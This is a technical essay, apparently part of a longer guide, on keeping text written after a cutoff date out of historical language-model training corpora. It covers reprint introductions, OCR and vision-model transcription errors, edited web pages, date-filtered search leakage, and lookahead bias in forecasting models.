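The crude rule did best on the random sample and reasonably well on fiction, although it cannot match *Robinson Crusoe* with *The life and adventures of Robinson Crusoe*. But these averages treat a date that is ten years too early the same as one that is ten years too late, and only the early one causes leakage. HathiTrust's own dates tend to err late, because the library uses them to determine copyright. Taking the earliest date in a group makes early errors more likely, because a single record with a wrong early year can date the whole group too early. If each of 20 editions has a 1% chance of such an error, there is an 18% chance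 that at least one has it. A careful builder would look for a second early copy from another library, or check the title page of the earliest one.

*NovelTM Datasets for English-Language Fiction, 1700-2009*, by Underwood, Kimutis and Witte, is the largest published attempt to sort out editions of English fiction. They started with 210,305 HathiTrust volumes. Removing extra copies of the same printing left 176,650, and keeping one copy of each title, preferably the earliest, left 138,164. The full list had more than twenty editions of *Middlemarch*. The final list still had two, because the 1871 edition had the subtitle *A Study of Provincial Life* and one from 1876 did not.

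For volumes not checked by hand, Underwood and colleagues used the author's lifespan to estimate the latest year the author could have written the text. For about 2% of the titles they checked, this estimate was at least half a century after first publication. At worst, an estimate that is too late excludes an old work. However, they did not try to separate introductions from the fiction, so even a correctly dated volume from a late printing could contain later text.

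Some builders may want to keep the duplicates. *Mapping Mutable Genres in Structurally Complex Volumes* (2013) presents an argument that frequently reprinted works should count for more in a historical collection. A builder can give these works more weight by repeating an early copy, which avoids the risk of including text added in later reprints.

### Comparing two editions to isolate the additions

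When the early copy is incomplete or badly scanned, the builder may need the later one. Aligning the two shows which passages are new. A program first finds word sequences that occur exactly once in each edition and uses as fixed points those that come in the same order in both. It then compares the text between neighbouring points word by word, which is easy because each stretch is short.

Most of the 1950 reprint would line up with the 1851 edition. The 3,000 words before the first fixed point would have no counterpart, so they are probably the introduction. An editor's footnotes would appear as short unmatched passages throughout the book, often near the end of a page. Single unmatched words are more likely to be transcription errors or spelling changes, so the program should treat an unmatched passage as an addition only if it reaches a minimum length, perhaps 20 words. It would then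 miss very short footnotes.

Alignment shows only that a passage is missing from the other copy. If Dickens added a preface to a later edition of a novel, the program would mark it as an addition, just as it would a modern editor's preface. Pages missing from the early scan would also appear as additions. Identifying which unmatched passages are late requires a person or a further check of the wording.

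When no early edition is available, comparing two late ones can help separate the original text from later additions. If different publishers reissued a novel in 1950 and 1965, each with its own introduction, the text common to both is mostly the novel. The comparison fails if the later publisher copied the earlier one's notes, or if both used the same modernised text.

### Finding added matter inside a single volume

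Often there is only one copy. If it has a reliable printing date before the cutoff, the builder doesn't need to check for added material, because nothing in the volume can be later than the printing. The builder needs to check only volumes with an unknown printing date and printings from after the cutoff that they still want to use.

A page's position is the simplest clue to what it contains. Introductions come at the front, often on pages with Roman numerals, and notes and indexes come at the back. Headings also help, as does the look of the page, since a title page has few words and the lines of an index are in alphabetical order. In *The Labeled Segmentation of Printed Books*, McConnaughey, Dai and Bamman (2017) trained classifiers on 172 such features. They hand-labelled all 294,816 pages of 1,055 books from 1750–1922 and found that about 11% of the pages were not main text.

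Their best classifier labelled 95.8% of pages correctly, but calling every page main text would be right 88.8% of the time, so the results for particular types of page are more informative.

| Type of page | Share of such pages found | Share of the pages given this label that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 99% | 97% |
| Table of contents | 84% | 84% |
| Preface or introduction | 64% | 74% |
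| Index | 63% | 89% |
| Appendix, including endnotes | 41% | 69% |

The classifier does worst on prefaces and introductions, which matter most here. It misses more than a third of these pages, which is unsurprising because they are continuous prose like the main text. Telltale words such as "preface" and "copyright" contributed far more than any other kind of feature, so a badly scanned heading could be enough to make the classifier miss an introduction.

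Even a perfect classifier of this kind would miss some later additions and remove some original text. McConnaughey and colleagues put authors' own prefaces in the same category as introductions by other people, so removing the whole category would also delete what the author wrote in 1851. They label whole pages, so a footnote added to a page of the novel would stay in the corpus. Their books also end in 1922, while a builder with a 1930 cutoff would apply the classifier to later printings, whose layout may differ.

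A cruder method is to cut a fixed share of every book. McConnaughey and colleagues tried removing roughly the first 10% and the last 6%, the average shares of front and back matter in their books. This correctly kept or removed only 85.7% of pages, fewer than if they had cut nothing. But in that score, removing a page of the novel counts the same as keeping a page of the introduction. A builder with plenty of text might accept losing some of the original, at least for late printings, if a missing first chapter is tolerable.

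Underwood (2014), in *Page-Level Genre Metadata for English-Language Volumes in HathiTrust, 1700-1922*, published labels giving the predicted type of each page in 854,476 volumes. The volumes all have printing dates before 1923, so the labels are mainly useful for corpora with earlier cutoffs, such as a collection of pre-1850 text that uses later reprints.

A builder who finds a preface or a set of notes still has to decide whether it was added later. The best evidence is a reference to something later than the work, such as a 1948 biography cited in a footnote to an 1851 novel. Editors also tend to discuss the author in the third person, mention "the present edition", and sign and date their introductions. Luo and colleagues removed lines crediting editors from part of TypewriterLM's corpus. This removes a modern name but leaves the editor's notes, so this cleaning, too, should come after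 the search for added matter.

A change of spelling or style partway through a volume is weaker evidence that some of the text was added later. If the introduction to a Polish book uses the modern spelling *komisja* and the story after it uses the older *komisya*, the introduction may be a later addition. Many Polish periodicals used the modern form well before 1918, so the contrast within the volume matters more than the spelling itself. This check doesn't work if the publisher modernised the whole book.

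### Translations and the Wolne Lektury residue

A new translation is entirely later text, even if the original is ancient. Bamman and colleagues therefore dated the *Attic Nights* of Aulus Gellius, who died around 180, to 1795, when its English translation appeared. Comparing wording does not help find translations, because a translation shares almost no word sequences with the original and few with other translations. The corpus builder has to rely on the catalogue, where translations are often hard to identify. Underwood and colleagues did not try to exclude them from their fiction lists for this reason, and because translations are arguably part of English literary history.

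The clearest example of the resulting leakage comes from Wolne Lektury, a Polish online library of literary texts that supplied about 0.7% of Wieszcz-XIX. The library transcribes works cleanly but modernises their spelling and adds closing notices with modern book numbers. Kocur's usual tests for later text depend on spelling and publishers' notices, so they would have wrongly flagged good documents. Kocur exempted the library from those tests and relied on its catalogue instead.

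The library's catalogue assigns each work to a literary epoch. Kocur removed the 269 documents labelled as interwar, along with some translations by Tadeusz Boy-Żeleński that a manual check had shown to be from the same period. In total, 277 documents were removed and 2,714 from the library stayed in the corpus.

The epoch describes the original work, so a recent Polish translation of an old foreign book has an old label. It also follows the author to some extent, so a late work can be filed under the period in which its author became established. After training the models, Kocur went through the library's own record for each remaining document and found that 696 were translations. Of these, 90 were certainly from after 1918:

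- 79 were translations still in copyright, which the library publishes under free licences.

- 11 were volumes of Proust that Boy-Żeleński translated in the late 1930s. The French originals of these volumes came out between 1919 and 1923, so they were too late for the corpus even before anyone translated them.

These 90 documents make up 0.04% of the corpus by bytes. Kocur's upper bound for this source is the 1,116 documents whose author or translator lived past 1918, which make up 0.38%.

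The percentages are small mainly because the library is a small part of the corpus. Within the library's own text, certain leaks make up around 6%, and the upper bound is more than half. A corpus built mostly from a library like this would have a much larger share of leaked text. The range of 0.04 to 0.38% covers only this library, and leaks in the scanned documents would add to it.

Removing all 696 translations, which make up 0.31% of the corpus, would have been an easy way to eliminate all 90 certain leaks, although most of the discarded documents might have been acceptable. A more selective rule would keep a translation only if the translator died before the cutoff or a dated early printing exists. Either rule needs the translator's name, which Wolne Lektury records but many catalogues omit.

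Dropping translations would still leave the modernised spelling. Strictly, an 1880 text in later spelling contains anachronisms throughout, even if every word is the author's. Kocur accepted this in return for clean text, because the much larger body of scanned documents has period spelling. A linguist studying spelling would have to exclude the library.

### Project Gutenberg files

Project Gutenberg is a volunteer library of free e-books, most of them out of copyright in the United States. Volunteers proofread the texts, which leaves far fewer errors than in raw OCR. *STONYBOOK* (2023) identified 17,289 English fiction books by 4,425 authors in the collection. According to Kocur, a language model limited to London texts of 1800–1875 also used texts from it.

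Many Project Gutenberg files, especially older ones, do not name the printed edition that the volunteers copied. The date at the top is usually the e-book's release date, so an Austen novel may have a date in the 1990s, and a filter on that date would reject the entire collection. The builder has to find the date of the work elsewhere and often has no printing date, which makes it hard to rule out a later introduction. For example, the collection's *Pride and Prejudice* follows an 1894 edition with a preface by the critic George Saintsbury. The preface would be leakage in a corpus that ends in 1850, but not in one that ends in 1930.

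Some of the collection is far too late for a corpus that ends in 1930. It has many science-fiction stories from 1950s magazines, which are free to copy because nobody renewed their American copyright. It also includes some recent works with their authors' permission.

The files also contain modern notices. Each has an introductory notice and a long licence, which a program can usually remove because standard marker lines separate them from the book. Volunteer credits and transcribers' notes are harder to remove because their wording varies and they often fall between the markers, next to the book's text. Finding where the book proper begins is difficult in e-books generally, since many follow no convention for naming or laying out their sections. *A machine learning approach to detecting start reading location of ebooks* describes an Amazon classifier that finds the start of Kindle books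 with 95% accuracy. But it is designed to take readers past pages such as dedications, so it might not skip a long introduction.

A builder can recover much of the missing information by matching each file with dated scans of the same work. The text must have existed by the date of the earliest matching scan, and aligning the two shows anything in the file that the scan lacks. Because the Gutenberg text is nearly free of errors, only the scan's errors reduce the similarity, so a match should be easier to find than between two scans. Files without a match need to be checked by hand, and a strict builder would leave out any that nobody can date.

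## Text added or changed by scanning and transcription

A first edition with a correct catalogue date can still bring later text into a corpus, because library processing, scanning and transcription software can each add words. Most of these additions are short and standard, so a program can delete them. The hardest to remove come from the newest transcription software, which sometimes inserts a modern fact into an otherwise authentic page.

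### From the shelf to the text file

| Stage | What it can add or change |
|---|---|
| A library receives and catalogues the book | Bookplates, ownership stamps, donors' names, shelf marks |
| A scanning service photographs the pages | Terms of use at the front, a notice on each page |
| Software transcribes the images | Misread letters and scrambled columns; with newer software, invented or modernised words |
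| A second program corrects the transcription | Modern spelling, guesses at damaged words |
| A website publishes the text | Web addresses, markup, identifiers |

Stamps and bookplates are leakage only if they date from after the corpus's cutoff, so a bookplate from 1890 is legitimate in a corpus that ends in 1913. Scanning notices always date from after the cutoff. Google adds "Digitized by Google" to the pages of its downloadable scans, so a 400-page book can contain the phrase 400 times, and language models learn repeated phrases easily. Luo and colleagues report that TimeCapsuleLLM, the model trained on London texts of 1800–1875, still produces it. A model learns very little about the modern world from the phrase, but the phrase shows that the cleaning was incomplete.

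For TypewriterLM's corpus, Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete several kinds of added text:

- ownership stamps, library mottoes, catalogue identifiers and donors' notes, in the Harvard books and similar sources

- web addresses and HTML entities (codes that stand for special characters on web pages), in every source

- the publishers' lines and editors' credits mentioned earlier

The publishers' lines are mostly as old as the book, so deleting them does little to reduce leakage. Another rule, meant to remove OCR debris, deletes every paragraph under 100 characters in the Harvard books. It also removes the 19-character notice "Digitized by Google" wherever that is its own paragraph, and presumably short lines of dialogue too.

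A rule that looks for an exact phrase misses copies that OCR software has misread. The software often misreads Google's logo, for example, as strings such as "VjOOQIC". It is safer to search for any line that recurs in the same position on many pages, regardless of its wording.

A builder also has to decide whether to delete the notice or the whole document, and deleting only the notice is better when the rest of the book is sound. Kocur deleted lines with watermarks and web addresses from the Polish scans, and these lines made up 0.3% of the text. A later audit excluded whole documents, which reduced the number containing "digitized by" from 38 to 0. It kept 3,021 documents containing "http" because the addresses were watermarks on genuine period pages.

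### Errors that hide later words

Conventional OCR software recognizes text mainly by the shapes of letters. When it fails, it tends to produce non-words such as "tbe". These errors don't add text from after the cutoff date, but they can hide it, because a search for "television" will not find "teievision".

The usual measure of such errors is the character error rate, which is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to correct a transcription, divided by the length of the correct text. The word error rate is the same calculation with words. Kocur drew twenty passages of about 400 characters from twelve scanned documents and was able to correct eleven by hand. Their character error rate was 0.68%, or 30 edits in 4,434 characters. If errors were independent, a ten-letter word would be transcribed correctly about 93% of the time at that rate. A search for such words from a list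 would then miss about one mention in fifteen, which hardly matters for a late document that uses several modern words. At an error rate of 21.55%, which one common OCR program reached on eighteenth-century Russian books, only about 9% of ten-letter words would be transcribed correctly.

The other nine passages could not be corrected. The software had interleaved two columns line by line, included a fragment of a neighbouring article, or cut off a clause in the middle of a word. Many words in such passages are intact, so a word list still works, but a search for a phrase may fail, and a reader who finds a late word can't tell which article it came from. With only twenty passages, the share of uncorrectable text could be from about a quarter to two thirds.

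The 0.68% figure may also be too low. Kocur corrected the passages from context, without the page images, and so would have missed any misreading that produced a plausible word or year.

An automatic check can cover the whole corpus but detects fewer kinds of damage. Kocur counted words with a symbol or a capital letter in the middle, words with a digit attached, and longer words with no vowel. These made up 1.83% of the words in the scanned documents and 0.26% in the clean transcriptions from Wolne Lektury, so about 1.57% of the scanned words were probably corrupt. The worst scanned document had a rate of 20.89%. Finding no modern words in a document this damaged is weak evidence that it is early.

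### What poor transcription costs a model

OCR errors also make the text much less useful for training. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaged the results over 63 tests. With the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional OCR text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the OCR text with regular expressions (search-and-replace patterns) raised this to about 70%.

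Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, describes a similar effect on a very small scale. The files happened to be ordered with clean books first, and the model became steadily worse when it reached a collection full of OCR errors and broken words. This is weaker evidence than talkie's controlled comparison, because a sudden change of material can itself worsen a model's scores.

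Simple cleaning with search patterns suits a date-bounded corpus because it more than doubles the value of the text without adding information about later events. Human transcription would be better still but far too slow, since one person typing 60 words a minute would need more than 25,000 working years to type out talkie's 260 billion tokens. The remaining gap between cleaned text and human transcription is therefore a strong reason to transcribe the pages again with better software.

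### Transcription by vision-language models

The better transcription software is usually a vision-language model, which takes an image and generates text one piece at a time, as a chatbot does. Each piece depends on the image and on what usually follows the preceding words. When a page is smudged or unusual, the model can produce a likely word instead of the one on the page, and it learned which words are likely mostly from modern text.

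Levine and colleagues found that such models are more accurate than conventional OCR but tend to insert modern facts into the corpus. They do not give a rate or an example. A model could plausibly transcribe a damaged reference to President Roosevelt in a 1905 newspaper, meaning Theodore, as "President Franklin D. Roosevelt". The catalogue and title page would both have the right date, so checking the document's date would not reveal the error. Only the page image would show that the name was wrong.

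Published studies mostly measure altered spelling and invented words, not modern facts. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko tested 11 models on 1,030 pages from 428 Russian books of 1750–1800. The pages came from a limited-access collection and had never been transcribed online, so the models could not have memorised them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a character error rate of 3.36%, while three existing OCR systems had rates between 21.55% and 45.96% on a 100-page sample.

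The models' errors went in both directions in time:

- **Modernised spelling.** Russia abolished the letter ѣ in 1918. OpenAI's models replaced between 2.3% and 6.1% of its occurrences with the modern е. The models did much worse with ї, which Russian printers were gradually abandoning during the eighteenth century. The best model kept 30.3% of these letters and the worst 2.1%. They mostly wrote і instead, which was itself in use until 1918, so this error moves the spelling forward by decades and not all the way to the present.

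- **False archaisms.** Some models inserted letters that Peter the Great's reform had removed by 1710. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about once per document, GPT-4.1 about once in three documents, and Claude 3.7 never. Describing the period in the prompt reduced the average from 0.23 to 0.13 per document, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Levchenko concludes that the models treat old Russian as a single style across all periods. For a date-bounded corpus, the modernised letters are the more serious error, because they are anachronisms in a text from 1760. The false archaisms add nothing from after the cutoff, but they could mislead anyone who uses spelling to estimate a document's date.

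These models are no longer current, but studies from 2026 found related problems, even in a model trained for the task. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) trained two systems on about 195,000 lines of eighteenth-century type, some of them synthetic, and compared them on some 10,000 lines of English. The vision-language model, a version of Qwen, had a character error rate of 0.60%, against 1.05% for TrOCR, a dedicated text recogniser. But Qwen changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy" to "employ". It also changed "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the meaning. "Ancient" and "merely" were ordinary eighteenth-century words, so neither a dictionary nor a list of modern words would flag them.

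Transcription models can invent text even when instructed not to. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, transcribed 175 typewritten pages from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship. They told the models that accepted instructions to preserve the spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text. Models still filled unreadable areas with plausible words, added people to lists of names, and replaced one person or country with another, usually where the page was clearly legible. On a typical page, the best model had an error rate of 1.72%, against 5.74% for the best conventional system. A swapped name barely changes the error rate, although it may be the most important word on the page. Gardella and colleagues describe these errors but do not count them, so it is still unclear how common they are.

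Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested more directly whether models transcribe what is on the page or substitute what is likely to be there. They altered characters in Greek and Arabic texts, produced clean images of the altered texts, and asked each system to transcribe them exactly. In Greek, the alterations raised the error rates of five vision-language models by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points, but those of two conventional systems by only 2.8 to 6.1. The Arabic results were similar. The models may have changed the text to something more familiar, or unusual letter sequences may have been harder for them to read. Either problem could also affect old spelling, which is unfamiliar to modern models too.

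### Correcting old transcriptions with a language model

A cheaper option is to use a language model to correct errors in existing OCR text. The model usually works without the page image, so its replacements for damaged words are only guesses.

*ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports on four teams that corrected English, French and German texts from the seventeenth to the twentieth century. Their systems could greatly improve poor transcriptions, but they often changed text that was already nearly clean. The scoring ignored capitals and punctuation because the contest aimed to make archives easier to search. A system that is suitable for search may still change too much text for a historical corpus.

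Average error rates can also hide this damage, so Ehrmann and colleagues added a second score. It gives each passage +1 if the correction improved it, −1 if it made it worse, and 0 otherwise, then averages the results. A system that greatly improves 10 passages and slightly damages 90 might have a good average error rate, but it would score −0.8. The second score is more relevant to a date-bounded corpus because the builder wants to know how often the corrector damaged sound text.

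The effect of correcting OCR output depends heavily on the model, and also on the language. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), the best combination of OCR and correction reached a character error rate of 1.53% on historical newspapers. A smaller model, Qwen3 32B, raised the error rate of one OCR system from 3.66% to 4.80%, because it tended to add text instead of repairing it. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that the same correction method significantly improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek and worsened six of seven in Arabic. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found no systematic improvement from correction and describes it as counterproductive where scholars need the original wording.

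A builder who still wants to use a corrector could run its changes through a program that accepts a correction only if it turns a non-word into a word from a period dictionary by changing one or two letters. The program would reject any added word or altered number. This would fix "tbe" and block "Franklin D.", but leave the badly damaged passages as they were.

### A transcription system trained on period text

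Levine and colleagues are developing a "vintage OCR" system and plan to retranscribe talkie's corpus with it. A system that learned language only from text before the cutoff date can still invent words, but it has no later facts to insert. It could put a 1920s phrase into a book from 1850, which would be an error but not temporal leakage in a corpus that ends in 1930.

Levchenko's results suggest that a specialised system can be very accurate. A recogniser trained on only 575 corrected pages of the same kind of type had an error rate of 1.83%, about half that of the best general model. But specialised training alone does not remove modern knowledge. Vesalainen and colleagues started both of their systems from existing modern models, and Qwen still modernised spelling after training. A strict corpus builder would have to train the system's language component from scratch. The training transcriptions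 would also have to come from people or from carefully checked OCR, because transcriptions made by a modern model could pass on its insertions.

Until such a system is available, the choice depends on how strict the date limit must be. Cleaned conventional OCR is the safer choice for a test as strict as Hassabis's, despite its lower efficiency. If the model will be used mainly for conversation, a modern transcriber may be acceptable as long as the builder checks its output.

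### Comparing two transcriptions

One way to find errors is to transcribe the same pages with two different systems and compare the results. Gardella and colleagues found signs that conventional systems and vision-language models make errors in different places. If a phrase appears in the model's version but is missing from the conventional one, the model may have added it. Many digitised collections already include older OCR text, so the second version is often free.

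Most disagreements will be harmless. Vesalainen and colleagues measured word error rates of 2.48% and 3.89%. At those rates, if the errors were independent, the two versions would differ on about 6% of words, or about 6,000 words in a 100,000-word novel. A program can ignore pairs that differ by a letter or two, such as "tbe" and "the", unless the difference is in a name or a number. Someone then has to check the remaining differences, especially added phrases, against the page image.

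The two systems being compared need to be as different as possible. Gardella and colleagues found that several vision-language models filled the same unreadable area with different words, and a comparison would expose those invented words. But two models trained on the modern web could both supply the same famous name. Running one model twice is an even weaker check because the model can repeat its mistake, but it does reveal unstable models. In a British Library project on old playbills, Qwen and Mistral models sometimes produced significantly different text from the same image on two attempts, which was one reason the project rejected them.

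The comparison works worst on badly damaged pages. The conventional version of these pages may be pure noise, which is useless for checking the model's version, and the model is also most likely to produce text that isn't on the page. For a date-bounded corpus, dropping such passages is usually better than accepting text that nobody can verify.

### How cleaning can distort a later audit

Cleaning can also remove the evidence that a later check depends on. Kocur dropped every line of four or more words in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. This removed 9.9% of the lines and 12.3% of the bytes in the scanned documents for which Kocur had kept the original text. But the filter mostly removed tables, price lists and other lines full of numbers, so the dropped lines contained 52% of all the digits and, as mentioned earlier, 47% of the numbers between 1919 and 2029.

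Kocur's audit for late dates then searched only the text that remained. Suppose a late document mentions two years after 1918, and each mention has a 53% chance of surviving the filter. Both would survive only 28% of the time, so a rule that requires two late years would miss the document nearly three times out of four. The real effect was probably smaller, because the audit looked for years in phrases such as "in the year 1925", which occur more often in ordinary sentences than in tables. Still, after this kind of cleaning, a low count of late years is weaker evidence that the corpus contains few late documents.

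Quality filters can introduce another bias. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with OCR scores above 92. Modern print usually scans better than old print, so such a threshold may favour modern books misdated as old. If 1% of a collection is misdated modern books, and the filter keeps 90% of those but only 60% of the rest, the misdated share rises to about 1.5%.

As with title-page dates and editors' notes, the search for anachronisms should therefore come before the cleaning, which means keeping the original text. Misread years and scanning notices will cause more false alarms in the uncleaned text, but a person can dismiss those by looking at the page. Kocur kept the original text of 91.3% of the scanned documents, so a new audit would need to download only the rest again.

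## Web pages and other digital text that change after their date

Web pages need no scanning or transcription. They are also easier to date than print in one way, because crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk, record when they fetched each one. If a crawler saved a page on 20 March 2015, every word in the saved copy existed by that day, whatever date appears on the page.

Digital text is harder to date than print in one respect, because a publisher can change a page at any time without updating its stated date. Revising a book leaves the earlier copies unchanged, but editing a web page replaces the old version, which is lost unless somebody saved it.

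Crawl dates are mainly useful for corpora with recent cutoffs, because large-scale archiving of the web began only in the 1990s. Someone building a corpus that ends in 1930 learns very little from the fact that a transcription was online in 2005.

### Where a page's date can come from

Suppose a corpus has a cutoff at the end of 2016. A local newspaper posted an article about a planned bridge on 12 March 2015. In June 2021, an editor added a paragraph saying the bridge had opened two years late. Crawlers saved the page on 20 March 2015 and again on 9 August 2021. Only the original article belongs in the corpus. A corpus builder who has only the 2021 copy could look for a date in several places.

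| Source of the date | Date it gives | Effect of filtering by it | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication date in the markup (the code behind the page) | 12 March 2015 | Keeps the article and the new paragraph | Stays the same when the text changes |
| Modification date in the markup | June 2021, if the newspaper's software updates it | Discards the page | Often missing or out of date |
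| Web address containing /2015/03/12/ | 12 March 2015 | Keeps the article and the new paragraph | Stays the same, because a new address would break links |
| "Last-Modified" header, sent by the server with the page | Often 9 August 2021, because many servers build a page when someone requests it | Discards the page | Often missing, or just the time of the download |
| Crawl date | 9 August 2021 | Discards the page | Can be decades later than the text |
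| Revision history | The date of each version | Keeps the 2015 version only | Few news sites publish one |

When a page has been edited, its publication date and the date in its web address tend to be too early, which lets later text leak into the corpus. The crawl date is safer, like the printing date of a book, because it can only be too late, and that error only excludes text that belongs in the corpus.

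Here the builder can also avoid losing the article, because the copy from 20 March 2015 has it without the new paragraph. The best method is to use the last copy a crawler saved before the cutoff, instead of downloading today's page and relying on its stated date. If nobody saved the page in time, a strict builder would leave it out.

Wikipedia keeps nearly every version of its articles, so a builder can take the last one saved before the cutoff. The stored source text is better than the displayed page because Wikipedia displays old versions with the current wording of any shared templates. Similarly, when a web archive displays an old page, panels that load separately may come from a later capture.

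Figures in databases also change. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that many databases do not report the original values. A table labelled 1999 could therefore contain numbers first published in 2002.

### How often search engines return later information

Researchers who back-test forecasting systems often let them search the web with a filter meant to return only pages from before a given day. Paleka and colleagues tested such a filter by searching for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limiting results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

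El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return pages containing information from after the cutoff. They took 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus and used the day each question opened as its cutoff. They collected about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter, and did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model graded each page for information from after the cutoff.

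| Measure | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer or a strong clue to it | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer directly | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The share of pages is the most useful figure for a corpus builder, because the figures for questions depend on how many pages the researchers collected per question. On Google, the share was about 46% for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022 but 27% for cutoffs in 2025, as expected if pages gather edits over time. The share is probably lower across the whole web, because these pages are about disputed events and editors have reason to keep updating them. The grading matched human grades exactly on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

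El Lahib and colleagues found four ways for later information to get past the filters:

- **Edits.** A database of missile tests first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.

- **Surrounding material.** The main text of a 2016 article was unchanged, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

- **Wrong modification dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

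- **Omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Software that extracts only the main text of a page would remove the list of related articles, but it wouldn't help with the other three. Checking modification dates would not have caught the page about NATO.

The leaked pages made a forecasting model look much more accurate than it was. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained the answer or a strong clue. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The test used only the 93 questions that had at least one page with the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

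Search results can leak later information even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. These pages may all be genuine, but a present-day system ranked them. Corpus builders who select old documents with a modern search engine or quality filter risk a similar bias, because the selection can favor topics that became important later.

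### Old text in new crawls

A crawl date is the latest date that text in the crawl could have been written, and much of the text is far older. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) is an influential study of the consequences for language models. Developers usually state one cutoff for a whole model, but Cheng and colleagues suspected that a model's knowledge of a particular source, such as Wikipedia, could end much earlier. They defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version of that source that the model matches best.

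To estimate each model's effective cutoff, they collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity, like bits per byte, is higher when a model predicts a text poorly. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff.

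The method worked well on models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. Perplexity was lowest for that month. But RedPajamas, a model whose training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, matched the versions of mid-2019 best. When Cheng and colleagues searched its training data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. They found two causes:

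- **Old text in new crawls.** A crawl from 2023 contains many Wikipedia versions dating back as far as 2016, partly because other websites copy articles and don't update them.

- **Failed removal of near-duplicates.** Developers try to keep one copy of each text, but their programs missed versions that differed slightly, sometimes only in spacing. The old versions therefore piled up and outweighed the single new one.

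Both problems make a model's knowledge older than its stated cutoff, which is the opposite of leakage. But copied pages can also cause leakage. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site and still ended up with Wikipedia text from other sites. Similarly, a builder who uses the 2015 version of a page could still admit the 2021 version from a site that copied it along with the page's original date.

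*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) later tested the method on 13 models. The method's estimates differed from the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average, while two methods based on the verb tense that a model associates with each year were off by only 0.85 and 0.75 years. This comparison is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who wanted to date one source and not the whole training set. For Pile models, for instance, it counts the estimate of March 2020 as six months too early, although the Pile's copy of Wikipedia was made that month.

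Stated cutoffs are also still unreliable. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports measurements in which the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before the date their developers gave. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for months, so the training data of a model trained soon afterwards contains little about it. Developers may also add later material in the final stages of training, so a stated cutoff is not a safe upper limit. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date, which works as a limit for the same reason that a crawl date does.

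### Lookahead bias and models for each year

Yan and Tang's poster on their DatedGPT models gives an example of lookahead bias, which occurs when a model recalls an outcome instead of forecasting it. A model asked to predict companies' 2020 risks from their 2019 earnings calls mentioned COVID-19 in 6.8% of its answers, although the disease did not yet have that name in 2019.

Telling a model to ignore what happened later does not solve the problem. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as month-end share prices. In a controlled set, GPT-5 correctly answered questions about 76% of the facts but claimed to know only 38%. When the instructions gave a past date, models mostly stopped claiming to know the answers but were just as accurate when they answered.

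*Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models*, a December 2026 survey by Engelberg, He and colleagues, describes two better remedies. One is to have a language model repeatedly remove names and other details from the text until nobody can identify the company. This takes few resources, but it also removes useful information, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that models have worked out hidden names and dates from small clues. The other remedy is to train a separate model for each year on text available by then, so that a researcher forecasting 2015 uses the 2014 model. This works only if the dates of the training text are right, and the main series of such models rely on different dates.

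ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT rely on publication dates. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained the models for 1999 on 7 billion tokens from before 2000, then continued the training year by year to 2024 with another 65 billion tokens. They acknowledge that some recorded dates may be wrong, for example in scanned documents, though their tests on presidents and major events found no leakage. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* describes the publication timestamps as verifiable, but a page with a correct timestamp may still have been edited later. A page from 2005 misdated to 1999 would leak into the models for 1999 to 2004 and be harmless in later ones. The first ChronoBERT would have been trained on that page more than 70 times, once for each pass through its small corpus.

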